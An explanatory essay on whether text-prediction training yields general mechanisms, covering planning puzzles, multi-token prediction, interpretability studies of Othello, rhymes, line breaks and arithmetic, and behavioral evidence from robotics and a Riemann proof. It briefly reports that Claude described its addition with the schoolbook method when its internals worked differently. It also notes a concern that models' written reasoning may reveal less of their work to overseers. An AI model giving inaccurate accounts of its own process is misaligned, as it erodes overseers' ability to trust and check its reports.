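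Bachmann and Nagarajan scored their models only on the answer. In pretraining, a model is normally scored on every token, which for this puzzle would include the list of arrows. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained left-to-right models this way and found that they could learn the puzzle perfectly. Predicting the list seems to help a model learn the graph's structure, although Trainin and colleagues don't fully explain why.

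The number of examples that these models needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Diffusion models needed far fewer because they could start at the goal and work backwards. When Trainin and colleagues changed the puzzle so that both kinds of model had to learn the same steps, the difference in data disappeared. They conclude that the diffusion models had learned an efficient way to avoid planning ahead, and may be no better at planning. Their results support the weaker claim that next-token training can take an impractical amount of data to teach the puzzle, rather than the claim that it can't teach it.

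### Different mechanisms with the same loss

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, got next-token training to succeed on much larger versions of the puzzle. They had the model memorise one enormous graph by training it on individual arrows, instead of putting a new graph in every prompt. They also trained it on complete paths to some of the endpoints and tested it on the rest. On graphs with up to 50,000 points, it picked the right first step for unseen endpoints up to 100% of the time.

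The network had given points on the same path similar internal representations, so it could find the first step by looking for the neighbour of the start whose representation was most like the goal's. If a model had instead memorised the arrows in a lookup table, it would have had to chain together as many as ten lookups to find the first step, which ought to be extremely hard to learn without supervision on the intermediate steps.

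This arrangement also appeared when the model trained only on individual arrows and never had to find a path. In small experiments, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the representations of the points so that the network had to use a lookup table, and it still fit the same training data. The training objective therefore doesn't explain why the network learns the more useful arrangement. Difficulty of learning doesn't explain it either, since the lookup table took two training steps in these experiments and the other arrangement took about a hundred.

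The loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. Two networks can also have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with equal pretraining loss and found that larger models did better than smaller ones on other tasks. Models trained by standard methods also did better than models deliberately trained to transfer badly. A model's generality must therefore come partly from its size and the solutions that training tends to find, not from the objective alone.

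### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token objectives score a model on several upcoming tokens at once. In principle, this asks for nothing new, because exact next-token probabilities already determine the probability of the token after next:

$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) \, p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}, x_{t+1})$$

But the new objective can change what the model learns. On the path puzzle, a model that has to predict two points ahead hasn't been shown the point in between, so it can't simply follow an arrow from that point.

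*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to predict one extra token was enough to solve the puzzle with two paths of five points. After 500,000 examples, accuracy reached 100%, compared with 50% under ordinary next-token training. The model still wrote one token at a time when tested, so the difference came entirely from training. The paper also proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, this training makes the first layer pick out the goal and the second trace the path back from it.

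Huang and colleagues also tried graphs that branch at every point, where following arrows blindly no longer works. Ordinary training improved with more data on these graphs, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. They conclude that blocking the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token training.

A method from Apple goes further by having the network run several internal steps at chosen points in a text before it outputs a token. Training scores those steps against the tokens that come next. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Sudoku and other puzzles, and the table shows its results along with those of Huang and colleagues. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number. In 3-SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

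| Task | Next-token training | Training that looks further ahead | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path puzzle | 50% | 100% | Two tokens at once |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% | Seven tokens at once |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 87.5% | Seven tokens at once |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 35.5% | Internal steps |
| Logical questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 91.8% | Internal steps |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 21.5% | Internal steps |

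The internal steps also give the network more computation, which could account for some of the improvement. Noci and colleagues checked this by giving another model the same number of extra steps without training them to look ahead. It did no better than the ordinary model on full-sized Sudoku, so extra computation alone doesn't explain that result.

Looking ahead can also help when there is no single right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, although the word comes last. In an abstract version of this task, a model learns a graph in which each "parent" has several "children", and must produce new examples of two children followed by their shared parent.

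The easy way to produce an example is to choose a parent and then two of its children. Next-token training instead encourages the model to infer the parent from the two children, so it has to learn separately which children share a parent. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the model needs to learn about 5,000 facts if it chooses the parent first, but about 250,000 if it learns the pairs. On tasks of this kind, multi-token training increased the share of outputs that were valid, new and different from one another by almost five times.

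Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data, not as something next-token training can't do, and they expect the gap to shrink as data increase. When they moved from puzzles to summarising news, the gain in variety was slight and didn't appear in smaller models. There is little evidence either way about ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token training might produce stories with arbitrary plot twists, but they hadn't shown the failure in very large models.

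Some developers have adopted multi-token prediction anyway. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, two large Chinese models, as examples, and notes that the method can also speed up generation. Even the pretraining of these models is not purely next-token prediction, though it still trains them to predict text.

The near-perfect scores for reversed answers suggest that a left-to-right model can also solve the path puzzle by writing the path backwards before answering. Each token then follows from a single arrow. But the training data have to include this kind of working, or later training has to reward it, and people often publish answers without their reasoning.

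## What is found inside trained models

Two networks can reach the same loss in different ways, so researchers have to look inside a network to learn whether prediction training builds general procedures or a collection of shortcuts. They have found both, sometimes in the same model.

### Probes and interventions

For every token in the input, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers. Suppose they want to know whether a network that predicts chess moves keeps track of the white queen. They can collect its activations from thousands of positions, label each position's activations with the queen's square, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

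An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed the answer itself. In a chess model, for example, activations carry information about the earlier moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the queen's position from those. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe is nearly as accurate there, training has added little.

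Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They may crudely set the activations to zero (called ablation) or replace them with activations from a different input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas with the activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore been identifying the state and then finding its capital. But they also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, working alongside the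 two-step route.

Single neurons in language models usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of one model, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

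### A board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello games, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Each transcript listed only the squares played, such as "C4". The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours.

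Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 80% of a collection of 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained a further version without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

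Whether a move is legal depends on the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times since a player placed it. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

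| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top choice | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Linear probe errors | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe errors | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so it wasn't simply reconstructing the board from the moves. But a linear probe worked poorly even on the trained network, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why. The network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was, so a linear probe worked much better when its labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe for "black" works poorly because black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

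Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this in later layers because those layers partly restored the original colour. If the network was using its internal board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board.

The predictions did change. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. If its predictions had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur, so it must have computed them from its internal board.

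The Othello network's internal representation of the board is a world model by any ordinary definition, and the network had no post-training. This contradicts the claim that a network trained to predict strings can learn only which strings tend to follow which. A sceptic can reply that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves fully determine the board, whereas a newspaper article leaves out most of what was happening when someone wrote it.

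Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of more than 20 million random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. This held whether training started from random weights or from weights already trained on language, so neither earlier pretraining nor post-training explains the result. The models were worse at producing two moves in a row, with error rates of about 3% to 6%.

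Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity, using the method for aligning two languages that Søgaard had cited against the sceptics. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They seem too generous in considering this stronger evidence for an internal board than the original study. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves in roughly 15% to 38% of cases. Models can also resemble each other because they have learned the same shortcuts, and Yuan and Søgaard did no interventions to rule this out. Their study shows that many kinds of network can learn the game, but Li and colleagues' interventions are still the better evidence for a board.

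### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line comparing someone's hunger to "a starving rabbit".

The choice of "rabbit" began at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They increased the probability of "like", which sets up a comparison that can end with "rabbit".

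When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word. They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. The rest of the line changed to fit that word. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

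Next-token training can reward preparation for words that are still several tokens away. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activations at the line break, so training to reduce the error in predicting "rabbit" also adjusts the weights that produced those activations.

That explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards whole outputs, so it could have taught the model to plan ahead or strengthened a weak habit from pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may often write without planning.

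Later experiments on other models show why interventions matter, because a probe can find information that a model doesn't rely on. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. But when they intervened by swapping activations, they found that only the largest Gemma model they tested, with 27 billion weights, relied on that information.

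*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that, in many models, pushing the activations towards a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes. The two results may be compatible, since a strong push can make a model use information it would normally ignore. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which the representation of a planned word must cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. They have features for "accountant" that make them write "an" before it instead of "a", and ablating those features changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

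### Counting characters to place a line break

Emails, source code and old scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. Predicting such text well requires detecting when the next word won't fit on the line. A person can see this on the page, but a language model receives only a sequence of token numbers, so it has to learn how many characters each token stands for and count the characters in the line.

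Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model put the line breaks in the right places with high probability.

Take the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The third line is "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and", and the next word is "dedicated". The computation goes roughly as follows:

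1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives a position of about 39.
2. The model gets a line width of about 40 from the lengths of the previous lines.
3. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the two and find that almost no space is left.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. "Dedicated" needs ten characters with its space, so the line break gets a high probability.

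The model represents the character count as a position along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one responds most when the line is between 35 and 55 characters long, and another when it is between 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that respond when the mouse is in a particular location. To compare the count with the line width, an attention head in effect rotates the curve for one until it lines up with the curve for the other. Several heads do this at slightly different offsets, and their combined output gives a more precise estimate of the remaining space.

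Two interventions support this account. Ablating the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Gurnee and colleagues also took a passage whose current line had 42 characters and replaced the activity for that count with the activity for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

Although Haiku had been through post-training, this ability probably comes from pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and others, which found that predicting line breaks was one of the 400 most prominent skills in the smallest Pythia model, a base model with only 70 million weights. Gurnee and colleagues studied the mechanism only in Haiku. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the task on models with public weights, concludes that size alone doesn't determine how well a model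 places line breaks.

The mechanism is general in that it works at many widths and on any subject, but it does only one small job.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. These models were pretrained and had no further training on arithmetic, so the results are more direct evidence about prediction than those from Claude. The prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers and answers small enough to be single tokens. In the smaller Llama model, their main focus, the limit was 1,000.

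Researchers first swapped activations between arithmetic prompts to find which parts of the network affected the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the sums. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce the answers.

Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even, or fell within a certain range. For 226 minus 68, each neuron slightly raised the scores of some answers, and 158 ended up with the highest total, although no single neuron computed it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one of the researchers' types of rule.

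To test the explanation, the researchers removed all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on sums where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model could still solve some of the affected sums because other rules favoured the right answer. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. Pythia had apparently relied on such rules since it could first do arithmetic, rather than switching to them from another method.

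Together, the rules don't always produce the right answer. On the sums the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer less total support than on the sums it got right, even though slightly more neurons were relevant.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm. But rough rules can come close to an algorithm if they fit together well. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimates the sum as near 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works for any pair of two-digit numbers as long as the estimate is close enough, so the model doesn't need to have seen the sum before. It does rely on a memorised table of one-digit additions, as most people do.

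(Asking Claude how it got the answer doesn't reveal any of this. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how people usually explain addition.)

About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers add up to no more than 1,000, which is a lot for a few thousand neurons to cover without general rules. But these rules are less general than the procedure children learn in school, which works for numbers of any length. A rule about results between 150 and 180, for example, doesn't help with a 12-digit sum. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school procedure requires separate digits, and that these models received each number as a single token. A model that receives digits one by one might learn something closer to the school procedure.

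### A map with impossible streets and orbits without gravity

Another test for a world model is to give the network a new problem that anyone with an accurate picture of the world could solve. In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a working route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these routes contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets in physically impossible ways. The models also performed badly when detours were needed. According to Vafa, closing 1% of the streets reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

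In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. They reason that a network with a world model should build on that model when it learns the task. In Othello, for example, different orders of play can lead to the same board. Suppose someone labels each board 0 or 1 at random and trains the network further on a few labelled games. If the network uses a model of the board, it should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position.

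Vafa and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two games, $\phi(x)$ the board that $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ the label that the retrained network gives it. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the network treats games with the same board alike, and D-IB is high if it treats games with different boards differently. Both measures are needed, because a network that labelled every game 0 would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

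On Othello, the networks showed only a weak tendency to generalise by board. They tended more to group games by which moves were legal next, although quite different boards can allow the same moves. Li and colleagues' interventions showed that the network uses an internal representation of the board when predicting moves. The weak generalisation is consistent with that finding, but it suggests that the board isn't readily available for other purposes. Nikankin and colleagues also mention a 2024 analysis that found that the Othello network computes legal moves with many separate heuristics.

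In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer to predict the next positions, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it hadn't seen. The follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this transformer as similar in size to GPT-2 and trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

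The researchers then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point in its orbit. By Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A network that already represented these quantities should have needed few examples to learn the law, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules for the task it was trained on. Across their experiments, networks that did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the same world model.

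A reasonable objection to the planetary test is that a network that could represent ellipses would not need to represent gravity to predict the training data. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict such orbits very accurately from their geometry, without any theory of force. A network that represented ellipses would have a world model of orbits, though not the one that Vafa and colleagues were testing for. *From Kepler to Newton* uses a stricter definition, under which a world model has to capture why the planets move as they do.

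The objection explains why the network might not have discovered gravity by itself, but it doesn't explain as well why the network still failed to find one consistent law after being shown examples of the force. Prediction training had produced a method that was accurate for one task but of little use for a closely related one.

### Reuse across languages and formats

A mechanism that works across several tasks, languages or formats is more general than one that works in only one. The orbit network was trained on one kind of data for one task. A large language model has to predict many kinds of text with a limited number of weights, so it benefits more from reusing the same parts.

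Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features identified the language, while others represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and were largely the same in all three languages. Together they produced the word for "large" in the right language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had an important effect in all three.

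The researchers could change each part separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model give a word meaning "small" in each language, even though the replacement features came from an English prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap required activity at least four times the normal level, so it is better evidence that the three languages share a pathway than of how that pathway normally behaves.

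To see how common this is, Lindsey and colleagues measured what fraction of the features active on either a paragraph or its translation were active on both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low near the input and output, where the model handles particular words. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This fits the idea that larger models find more procedures they can share across languages, but the comparison covers only two models. English was still something like the default language for output.

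In the same study, one of the addition features responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in other kinds of text: a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and a spreadsheet whose costs rose by a fixed amount each month.

In one case, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The journal began around 1960, so the model could add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Addition helps a model predict academic text, though no one would have taught it addition to predict the dates of references.

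The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given a line of code that multiplied the sum of 4 and 5 by 3, it correctly predicted 27. Features for the sum pushed it towards answering 9, but features that detected the longer expression passed the 9 on to the multiplication instead.

Knowledge doesn't always carry over so well. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models learned to predict Othello moves from lists of squares, and those already trained on language often did worse than those that started from random weights. When trained on all the championship games, the GPT-2 model that had already learned language chose an illegal move 13.6% of the time, against 5.6% for the version that hadn't.

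### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these explanations cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. In the test with opposites, an important step was moving information this way.

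This probably makes the published mechanisms look tidier than average. Gurnee and colleagues suggest they found such a clear mechanism for line breaks because models do that task so well. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by looking at neurons and naming the patterns they recognised. Both methods could miss a mechanism that doesn't match any human idea. As a result, nobody can say what proportion of a large model's mechanisms are general.

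For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its work can now be studied only with interpretability methods. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

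The interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that individual neurons are easier to understand than most people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence, including a test in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If only a few neurons matter for each token, there is less to explain at each step. But it isn't clear whether this holds for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

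## Whether trained models behave generally

Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model, so most evidence about its generality comes from its behavior. That evidence covers three separate things: how many different kinds of tasks the model can do (breadth), whether it can do tasks that its training text doesn't contain (novelty), and whether it succeeds on every attempt and every close variant of a task (reliability).

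GPT-2 could attempt a modest range of tasks but did almost none of them reliably. The best models of late 2026 can do a wide range of tasks and have solved problems whose answers had never been written down, yet they still sometimes fail at things most people find easy.

### From text to a humanoid robot

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes GPT-3 as the first single model to do a wide variety of tasks without training for each one. Those tasks, such as translation and trivia, had text as both input and output. Controlling a robot is a harder test of breadth because the model has to turn what it has learned into movement.

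In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models used software that let them write and run code. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes. The firm then kept only the notes and code the model had written, and scored it on ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and task details.

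OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

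General models now compete with systems built specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated design. An earlier comparison on a simulated test called RoboColiseum was less favourable. The Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (华尔街见闻) says that four general models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised one at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The top two models in Playground's index are newer, which may explain some of the difference.

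It is harder to say whether robot control was a new kind of task for these models. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI presented the first Astra model in September mainly as a system for using computers. Its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. That suggests its skill at robot control was partly a by-product of other training. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can't rule out that it included robotics.

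### A proof that no text contained

Mathematics offers clearer evidence of novelty, because people usually know whether anyone has published a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is roughly that the number of primes up to $n$ is what you would expect if each whole number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than $\sqrt{n}$.

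The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, released a much shorter human-written paper only after Alpöge's announcement, so Claude had no published proof to retrieve.

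Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge. Borretti (2026), in *Re: Riemann*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and then found the full-scale setting that matched it. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence that Claude can take new steps than that it can choose a new direction.

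Other results give some evidence about choosing a direction. Physics World describes a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For 60 years, people working on it had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. A language model took a different route, which led to a correct proof in less than a page. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model that solved another famous open problem in a single attempt in May was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built only for mathematics.

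Theorem proving is not a new kind of task, since textbooks and journals are full of it. But the sceptical claim that these models succeed only near their training examples is much weaker than it sounds, because "near" has to include a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

A system can also produce something new without being general. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", the unexpected move with which AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. But AlphaGo could only play Go. The proof is evidence of generality mainly because it came from a family of models that also write code, answer questions about photographs and control robots.

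### How the proof entered the parrot debate

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced the news under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking the idea that language models merely stitch words together. Many people on social media missed the irony and scolded him for belittling the systems, so he added a note explaining the joke. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) makes the same point seriously and hopes the proof will change the minds of people who think AI is "just autocompleting like a spell check".

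The proof is evidence against the 2021 description of language models as "haphazardly stitching together" word forms, because Lean would have rejected the proof if any step had been invalid. It doesn't settle whether Claude grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, since theorem proving may need only form.

But a correct proof doesn't show that a model rarely makes mistakes, because people and programs can use a checker to discard failed attempts. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician vows never to trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, arguing that the model is only predicting text. The article's remedy is automatic checking, which supplies reliability that the models lack on their own. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

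### Whether a proof has to bring understanding

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that what Alpöge released isn't a proof in the sense that matters. Proofs have traditionally given mathematicians reasons to believe a result without trusting anyone else, because they can follow the argument themselves. This requires ideas that people can share and understand. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but De Toffoli and Duede argue that such a proof brings none of the insight mathematicians want.

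They have a point that an explanation was missing in the days after the release. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

This objection concerns the result's value to people, so it is mostly irrelevant to whether the system is narrow. Even if we don't call the 17 million lines a proof, Claude has still helped to establish something that nobody had established before. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) also separate a proof's formal correctness from how well it serves mathematicians' purposes. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* adds that being convinced of a claim is different from learning from its proof, whether a person or a computer wrote the proof. An unreadable proof by a person would also disappoint De Toffoli and Duede, but nobody would conclude from it that the person could do only one thing.

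The objection would matter to whether models are narrow if they could find proofs but never explain them, because explaining is also a task. The Riemann proof is poor evidence that models have this limitation. Alpöge put its length at about 60,000 pages, after admitting that his first figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. According to Landymore, he deliberately made the proof long because he assumed he couldn't produce anything readable, and he thought most of it was probably unnecessary. The one-page solution to the Erdős problem also shows that a model can find an argument short enough for people to follow.

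*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) reports a different objection. A fellow researcher held that AI isn't truly creative because it has never posed a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Asking good questions is a different skill from answering them, so a model that couldn't do it would lack a real ability. Häggström replies that this test is almost impossible to pass. A question takes years to become famous, and the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

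### Marks of the training task

The evidence against generality mostly concerns reliability. Much of it comes from "Embers of Autoregression", in which McCoy and colleagues looked for ways that training on text prediction affects a model's behavior. They chose tasks that one simple procedure solves in every case.

GPT-4 can get a common calculation right and a rarer one wrong, even when both require the same steps. It correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, a formula that is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 also answered 30 when counting the letters in a string of 30 and in a string of 29, and 30 appears far more often in text than 29.

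On the cipher test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13% when the answer was unlikely. To create the unlikely answers, the researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length and then shuffled most of the words, which produced answers like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

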